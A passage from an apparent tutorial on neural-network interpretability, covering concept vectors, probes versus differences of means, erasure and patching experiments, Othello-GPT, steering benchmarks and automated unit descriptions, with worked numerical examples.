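TCAV can mislead if the concept vector also captures something other than the named concept. In the invented example, if the network's score for "horse" is simply the activation of the first unit, the gradient is (1, 0) for every image and grass has no influence. We can fit a grass vector on the small set using Li and Kim's method, which takes the difference between two averages. The three images with grass average (4/3, 2) and the street image is at (0, 0), so the vector is (4/3, 2). The derivative of the score along this vector is 1 × 4/3 + 0 × 2 = 4/3 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. Grass appears to matter for every horse only because two of the three images with grass also show a horse.

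Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled. The significance test doesn't solve the problem, because the same grass pictures would give an entangled vector however often we changed the random images.

On the full set, horses are equally common with and without grass, so the grass vector becomes (0, 9/4), which is correct, and the derivative is 0. Because the TCAV score counts only positive derivatives, it is now 0, which would normally suggest that grass counts against horses. With real data, the derivative would fall slightly above or below zero by chance, and the score could jump to 1 or stay at 0.

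Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that more examples do not fix this. The variance of the vector shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the sensitivity to a neutral concept is still as likely to be positive as negative. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, Φ(*S*/τ), where *S* is the sensitivity, τ is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of exactly zero then counts as 0.5, and one that is 0.4 standard errors above zero counts as 0.66 instead of 1. If the errors are normally distributed and we had no prior expectation about the sensitivity, this number is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They also advise fitting one vector on all the examples, instead of following the usual practice, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), of dividing the random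 images among several vectors and averaging their scores.

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Entanglement comes from the examples, but the method of fitting the vector can also make it misleading. Brain researchers ran into this problem before TCAV existed. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with two sensors on a patient's head. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, even though it records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who relied on large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

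Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal. The pattern, which is (1, 0) here, shows where the signal appears. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that the best weights generally don't align with the signal, because they also have to cancel out distractors, meaning any variation unrelated to the signal.

In another of their examples, the two groups have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel. Within each group the channels vary together, with covariance matrix

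Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

If two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear separator is **w** ∝ Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), which here points along (1, 2). The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one because it helps cancel the noise. Projecting onto **w** gives a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

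We can convert the filter back into a pattern **a** by multiplying it by the covariance Σₓ of all the data, with both groups together:

**a** ∝ Σₓ**w** = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] (1, 2) = (2.67, 0)

The second channel correctly drops out of the pattern. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that when there are only two groups, the pattern is the difference between their means. The separator points the same way as this difference if the noise is equally strong in every direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates how the separator rotates away as the noise becomes more correlated, while the difference between the means does not change.

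Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector in image classifiers. They inserted concepts into images, such as a time stamp into photographs of skin, and found the true direction by comparing the activations with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a standard linear classifier were, in every convolutional layer of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The weights were better at separating the images.

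The choice of vector also affected TCAV scores. In a set of artificial birds, a single body part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, so the networks had to use it. In two of three networks, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier weights gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the time stamp by penalising sensitivity along the vector. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the time stamp was 62% before retraining, 54–60% after retraining with classifier weights and 26% with the difference of means. In the other two networks, this share barely changed with either kind of vector, but retraining with the difference of means raised accuracy on images with a time stamp from 54% to 73% in one and from 55% to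 61% in the other. With classifier weights, accuracy reached at most 60% and 55%, respectively.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found a similar contrast in language models when it shifted activations to make a model treat false statements as true, or the reverse. Shifting along the difference of means usually worked better than shifting along a logistic probe's weights, although both directions classified statements about equally well.

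Classifier weights also depend on the penalty the researcher chooses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a logistic probe for true statements was 98% to 100% accurate on its training data at each of four penalty strengths, but the features it relied on changed with the strength. The two horse rules in the previous section, 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂, differed for the same reason. A difference of means has no penalty to choose. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights when the aim is only to detect whether a concept is present.

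### What the difference of means keeps

A difference of means averages out variation unrelated to the concept, but it keeps whatever tends to accompany the concept. In the small set, the images with horses average (2, 2.5) and those without average (0, 0.5). The difference is (2, 2), so the supposed horse vector gives grass as much weight as horses. If we classify images by placing the cut at the midpoint of the two averages, (1, 1.5), the threshold is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 5. The horse on sand scores 4 and the empty meadow scores 6, so this cut misclassifies both.

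In the full set, the averages are (2, 5/3) for the images with horses and (0, 4/3) for those without, so the difference is (2, 1/3). The midpoint is again (1, 1.5), but its score is now 2.5. The three images with horses score between 4 and 5 and the others between 0 and 1, so this threshold classifies all six correctly. The vector still has a small grass component because the images with horses have slightly more grass on average.

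Classifier weights are sometimes the better choice. The weakly penalised rule 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, also fitted to the small set, is closer to a pure horse vector than (2, 2) and gets both new images right. Better examples help whichever method we use. If we can build pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as the same field with and without a horse, subtracting one from the other cancels out whatever they share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

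### Vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a concept vector performs when none of its training images contain the concept. They took activations from a block near the end of ResNet50, the photograph classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed. Their 148 concepts were objects such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept, they trained a logistic probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then ran it on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing it. They trained a second probe with those 50 images as its positive examples. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained on images that the first had misclassified as horses, and on no images of actual horses.

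On average, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary vector and its misaligned counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Ordinary vectors for two related objects were usually less alike. For example, "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

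We can apply the procedure to the invented example, where the vector (2, 2) from the small set wrongly accepts the empty meadow. If we treat the meadow as the only "horse" and the two streets as the negatives, the difference of means is (0, 3) − (0, 0.5) = (0, 2.5), which depends only on the grass unit. With the cut at the midpoint, this vector accepts any image whose grass unit exceeds 1.75 and classifies A to D correctly. Its cosine similarity to (2, 2) is 0.71.

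The 74% accuracy is strong evidence that a good score doesn't establish that a vector stands for its concept. The 0.62 similarity is weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary vector is spurious, because the second probe's positive examples were images that scored high along the first vector, which built in some overlap. Some of the misclassified images may also share real features with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that images mistaken for dogs often had features of living animals, which are part of what makes a dog recognisable.

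Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for different kinds of truthfulness in a language model, using a version that weights each direction by the covariance Σ of the data:

cos_Σ(**a**, **b**) = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** · **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

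Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to clean their vectors by subtracting each one's component along the misaligned vector. They then constructed images that strongly activate each vector. The images for the original "car" vector contained vegetation and road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction.

### Three checks on alignment

You can't tell from accuracy whether a vector is aligned with its concept, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. One is hard accuracy, which is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random scenes. A vector that detects horses by the pasture behind them should fail when the horse is somewhere else.

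The segmentation score measures where in the image the evidence comes from. A layer of ResNet50 consists of many channels, each with one unit for every region of the image. If there are *P* regions, region *p* contributes

φₚ = *b*/*P* + Σ *v*_{c,p} *h*_{c,p}, summed over the channels *c*

to the probe's score. The segmentation score is the share of all positive contributions that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

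Augmentation robustness measures how much the vector reacts to changes that leave the concept in place, namely flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change moves the activations by Δ**h**, and **v** has length 1, the robustness is

*R* = 1 − average of |**v** · Δ**h**| / ‖Δ**h**‖

It is 1 if the change has no effect along the vector and 0 if the change happens only along it.

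They compared vectors obtained from classifier weights, differences of means and segmentation probes, which are trained so that their contributions φₚ match the outline of the object. They also averaged classifier and segmentation vectors into mixed ones. Each method also had a translation-invariant version, which uses the same weight for a channel everywhere in the image. The table gives averages for vectors trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

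| Vector | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1 | 57.1 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 57.1 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, translation-invariant | 82.3 | 53.9 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
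| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 72.8 | 60.7 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 58.6 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Every method did badly on hard accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the drop may come from the editing, since an object pasted into a random scene looks unlike anything in the network's training data. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the drop. Segmentation probes did best. Their high segmentation scores are expected because they were trained on the same kind of outlines. They also need those outlines for every training image, and they are much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Translation invariance requires nothing extra and improved accuracy, hard accuracy and robustness to new backgrounds for all four methods in the table.

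Only the differences between methods are very informative here, even though the robustness values are high. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so even a meaningless vector would score close to 1.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, although it came closest to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues' experiments. The choice of concepts probably explains the disagreement. Cars usually appear with roads, so a difference of means for cars also captures the road, whereas a time stamp pasted into a photograph has no natural surroundings. Exceptions also have little effect on a difference of means. If 99 of 100 pictures of horses show grass, the single horse on sand barely moves the average, while a classifier can shift its boundary to get that image right. This fits the finding that classifier vectors kept improving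 as the number of examples rose from 10 to 250, but differences of means did not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend differences of means when examples are scarce and classifier weights when they are plentiful.

These vectors were only partly aligned with their concepts. ResNet50's 1,000 categories include 117 breeds of dog, so a "dog" vector should raise the scores of those breeds more than those of other categories. With each method that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested, a step along the vector raised the score of a dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other categories. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. Probes usually become more accurate in later layers, so a researcher who chooses the layer by accuracy alone could pick one where the vector matches the concept poorly.

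## How can one test whether the network uses what was found?

A probe or a concept vector shows what information we can read from a layer. To find out whether the rest of the network uses that information, researchers change the layer's activations, run the later layers, and check whether the output changes. The TCAV derivative predicts the effect of a tiny step along a vector, while these experiments make changes large enough to alter an answer. Researchers usually erase a property, replace an activation with one from another input, or add a concept vector.

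In the invented example, suppose again that the network's score for "horse" is the activation of the first unit, the horse unit. A probe on the grass unit finds the horses in the small set perfectly. But if we set the grass unit to 0 in every image, no horse score changes, so the network doesn't use that unit to recognise horses. Setting the horse unit to 0 lowers the score of every horse from 2 to 0.

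### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, erasing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) on BERT's last layer, with six grammatical properties and word prediction as the task. To erase a property, they fitted a linear classifier and subtracted from each representation its component along the classifier's weights. Li and Kim applied the same kind of subtraction to their grammar direction.

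A new classifier can often still find the property in what remains, so they repeated the step until a classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results in per cent. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because it could see them in this version of the task.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
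|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would give about 59%, yet erasing the boundary information did no harm. The last layer therefore contains decodable information that BERT doesn't need there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

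Erasure assumes that we can remove a property without removing anything else. In the invented example, the grass vector from the small set was (4/3, 2), which points partly towards horses. Image B, at (2, 3), lies along this vector. Erasing the vector's direction from image B leaves (0, 0), so the horse score falls from 2 to 0 and grass wrongly appears to affect it.

BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, and Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions to erase grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases. They then tried LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the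 property. It removed only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. Erasing grammatical relations this way lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%. Erasing parts of speech lowered it to 71.0% with 45 categories and to 90.2% with 12, while removing random directions left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use all three properties, but most of the original 87-point drop for grammatical relations came from removing other information along with them.

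*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit by its completeness *C* (how fully it changes the target property) and its selectivity *S* (how well it preserves other properties). Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0 because its completeness is 0.

Erasure can also be incomplete, because these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had largely rebuilt the information, so an unchanged output would not have proved that BERT didn't use it.

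### Replacing an activation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that erasure tests whether a network needs some information, while replacement tests whether the information is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". They copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the model then continues with "is" instead of "are", the copied activation was enough to change the verb.

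We can also copy only the part that lies along one direction. If **v** has length 1 and **h**ₛ is the representation of the source input, the patched representation is

**h**′ = **h** + [(**h**ₛ − **h**) · **v**] **v**

The patch leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged. Researchers can take **v** from a probe or find it with distributed alignment search, which trains **v** so that the outputs after patching match the predictions of a hypothesis about the network.

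Patching assumes that the copied value is compatible with the other activations in its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it may not be, and that a network may have several redundant ways of producing the same behaviour. A patch can therefore leave the behaviour unchanged even though the network uses the activation, if another route makes up for the change.

Patching and probing can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. These networks divide an image into small squares and keep a separate representation for each, plus one that summarises the whole image. In the early layers, patching the representations of squares that contained objects changed the network's count, although linear probes could barely read the count from them. In later layers, probes could read the count from the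 summary, but patching the summary had no effect until the final layers. The network probably computes the count from the separate objects and moves it to the summary before using it there.

### Adding a concept vector

Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector **v** to the activations:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength of the added vector. If we add a vector for honesty and a language model's answers become more honest, we have some evidence that the vector represents honesty. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on such methods and notes that the early ones assumed that each concept corresponds to a linear direction. Using a fixed vector also assumes that the same change means the same thing for every input.

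### Othello-GPT

In one well-studied case, researchers tested a probe's findings by editing the activations of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A person needs to know the current colour of the discs to work out which moves are legal, but the list of past moves does not give this directly.

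In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tile names, such as "E3", and the model learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

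Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of the tiles in every layer, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7%, compared with over 25% on the untrained network. The board therefore seemed to be present in a nonlinear form.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations **x** until the probe reported a board *B*′ that differed from the real one in a single tile. Each small step was

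**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*(*p*(**x**), *B*′)/∂**x**

where *p*(**x**) is the probe's output and *L* is its loss if *B*′ were the correct board. This resembles training, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several consecutive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited information and partly undo a single edit.

They compared the *N* legal moves on *B*′ with the model's top *N* predictions, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, judged by *B*′ in both cases. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model could not have learned its responses to those boards from examples of them.

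*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that the network also represents the board linearly when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", where "mine" belongs to the player about to move. The table shows the results, with each probe's accuracy taken from its best layer.

| Probe | Tiles read correctly (%) | Errors after an edit |
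|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0 | – |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7 | 0.12 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 | 0.10 |
| No edit | – | 2.72 |

The new labels suit the game better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which arrived at them independently, points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. This is the same kind of pattern as "horse or grass but not both", which no linear probe could detect in the invented example.

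Nanda and colleagues also used a much simpler editing method. They added one vector to each layer, such as the "mine" direction for a tile, instead of taking many small steps guided by a nonlinear probe. Their results confirmed that the model uses the board but overturned the conclusion that its representation is essentially nonlinear. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers had chosen labels natural to people watching the game. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model.

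The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably also has a shortcut. Editing the board representation in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors versus 1.99 without the edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labels, which suggests that the representation is not specific to one model.

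### Can an edit create the effect it is supposed to reveal?

An edit may produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of two units for one category fill a disc of radius *r*. Relative to the disc's centre, one input is at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Copying the first unit's activation from the first input to the second moves the second to (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it is √2 *r* from the centre.

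Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including patching along a difference of means, produce unnatural activations. Some of these are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix **W**, and **Wv** = 0, adding **v** does not change its output. But an edit can be harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not activate.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, while the second is dormant (always 0). The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so the first unit has no effect on it. With an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. We then patch in a value from the input 5, using a direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. The activations for the two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch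 splits this difference equally between the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if we had patched the third unit, which is the one the network uses.

The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that does not affect the output, then patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Copying both units in full also has no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model choosing between two names. Patching one direction within a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but patching the layer's whole output did not reduce it.

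Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a reply by Wu and others that such effects can still be meaningful. It notes that a direction that had passed the validation tests also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same location. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem, without losing accuracy, by training their edits to stay close to natural activations. That doesn't rule out dormant pathways, because a patch along a learned direction can activate one even when the patch is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs. A basic obstacle, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is that nobody knows in advance which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason.

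The edits to Othello-GPT also moved activations outside their usual range, certainly for the unreachable boards. But the edited model had to produce the right set of legal moves for thousands of boards. An accidental pathway is much less likely to do that than to switch an answer between two names.

### Good detectors can be poor at steering

We might expect a direction that captures a concept perfectly to be good for both detection and steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0.

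| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This fits Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. A probe's weights also cancel out distractors, so adding them to the activations changes more than the concept. ReFT-r1 did much better because Wu and colleagues trained its direction for detection and steering at once. Asking the model to include the concept worked best.

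Choosing latents of a sparse autoencoder that detect a concept better didn't improve steering either. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains this by distinguishing latents that track the input, which steer poorly even when they seem relevant to the concept, from latents that influence the output, which steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking latents by their correlation with a behaviour is not the best way to choose them for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The low scores in AxBench therefore partly reflect how researchers chose the latents.

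In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But steering with the difference of means led the model to make up more answers instead of fewer. A direction that promotes words such as "No" and "cannot" was better at making the model refuse, but it detected invented places only weakly. For another behaviour, wrapping data in formatting marks, a single direction both detected the marks and removed them in every test.

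The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Galeone and colleagues found that many different directions can detect the same thing, and that separately constructed directions were nearly at right angles even for the formatting marks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicted steerability more successfully, using a score for how well a concept lines up with the weights that turn activations into words. Steering towards a continent, which had a high score, raised the probability of the intended answer by up to 0.77 in one model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, which had low scores, the change was typically below 0.01.

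The gap also occurs with ordinary text and in other kinds of models. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining a passage's representations into one vector, for 17 concepts and three language models. The best reached an average AUROC of 0.78, but steering usually changed how often the concept appeared by less than 0.05 per word or word fragment. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish spatial from logical problems throughout the model Chameleon-7B, but interventions worked only in a small part of it.

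Failure to steer the network with a probe's direction is weak evidence that the network does not use the property, since another direction might work. Successful steering shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, but they may not use it for natural inputs.

### Predicting behaviour on new data

If a network uses a feature, that feature should remain informative when irrelevant details of the input change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They changed each of five tasks in two ways, for example by adding typos or switching to another language.

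In one task, the model had to decide whether a price fell within a given range. A plain probe on the last token of the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.955. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the score to 0.627. Counterfactual simulation makes the same prediction using features that patching has already shown to matter. It copies these features from the new question into runs on questions that the model had answered correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the known mechanism predicts. With the same change of symbol, its score fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

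Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 changed tests, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Part of the advantage comes from the features, since the same kind of probe averaged 0.78 on the causally tested features and 0.71 on the last token across the changed tests. In two of the five tasks, the two probes did equally well because the causally tested features were at the last token.

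Counterfactual simulation needs a mechanism that researchers have already identified. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from law to algebra, researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. On unchanged MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly worse than the 0.810 for the model's own confidence.

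## What do the inputs that excite a unit most reveal?

Probes and concept vectors start from a concept the researcher has already named. We can also start from a unit and ask what it responds to. The simplest way is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones, called the unit's top-activating examples. To study a direction instead, researchers sort the inputs by their score along it.

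In the invented example, suppose we don't yet know that the second unit responds to grass. In the small set, its highest activations are 3 for the horse in tall grass and 2 for the horse on grass, so it looks like a horse detector. In the full set, the empty meadow also has an activation of 3, so the top two images have only grass in common.

### Matching units to labelled image regions

Looking through images takes time, and two people may describe the same images differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this step for image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several collections of photographs in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Each channel of a layer applies the same detector everywhere in the image, and they treated each channel as one unit.

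For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds in only 0.5% of all image regions. They then enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. If *M*(*x*) is the marked area in image *x*, and *L*(*x*) is the area that people labelled with a concept, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|, summed over the images

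The IoU is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit receives the label with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

To try this on the invented example, we treat each image as a single region and set the threshold at 2. In the small set, the grass unit marks images A and B. These are exactly the images with horses, so the IoU for "horse" is 1. Grass also appears in D, so the IoU for "grass" is 2/3. In the full set, the unit marks A, B and F, and the IoU is 1/2 for "horse" and 3/4 for "grass". If nobody had labelled grass, the unit would still get the label "horse".

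Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels on units that people had already found interpretable. They asked raters whether each label described the image patches that most excited the unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection had few suitable names for simple colours and textures.

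The threshold of 0.04 is low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network with the best results. Scores are low partly because a unit's marked area covers about 0.5% of the images. If grass covers 10%, even a unit that responds only to grass can't score much above 0.05. The paper also points out that a match is not evidence that the network uses the unit.

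Later methods depend less on a fixed list of labels. Lee and colleagues describe one that allows combinations such as "water or river, but not blue". Another, MILAN, describes the image regions *E* that excite a unit most, choosing the description *d* that maximises log *P*(*d* | *E*) − log *P*(*d*). The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost any image. CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled regions because it uses a model that compares images with words. It finds which of 20,000 common English words best matches the images that excite a unit most.

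### Descriptions written by language models

Researchers usually have one language model describe the units in another. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this approach to Bills and others at OpenAI, who described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. GPT-4 wrote each description from five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

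To test a description, GPT-4 then read it together with new text and predicted the neuron's activation for every token. If the real activations are *a*ᵢ and the predictions are *b*ᵢ, with averages *ā* and *b̄*, the score is their correlation:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²]

Only about 1,000 of the neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf note that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description.

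A wrong description can also score well if the test inputs are too alike. In the invented example, suppose we describe the grass unit as "horses" and predict 1 for every image with a horse and 0 for the rest. On the small set, the correlation is 0.89 for "horses" and 0.77 for "grass". On the full set, it is 0.13 for "horses" and 0.84 for "grass". Testing on more inputs of the same kind can therefore favour the wrong description.

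Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use yes-or-no tests. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges whether a text activates the unit anywhere. In fuzzing, the model reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the description fits them. *SAGE* (2025) uses the description to write new text and checks whether that text activates the unit.

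People can also take such tests. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read descriptions of 50 units and chose which of two similar texts activated each unit. On average, they chose correctly for 43.67 units with the best method's descriptions and 31.67 with those of one competing method, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

### Why sparse autoencoders need names

Most of this work now describes the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations **h** as a longer list **z**, most of whose elements are 0, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the two steps are

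**z** = *f*(**W**₁**h** + **b**₁) and **ĥ** = **W**₂**z** + **b**₂

where *f* turns negative numbers into 0. Each element of **z** is a latent, and each column of **W**₂ is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|

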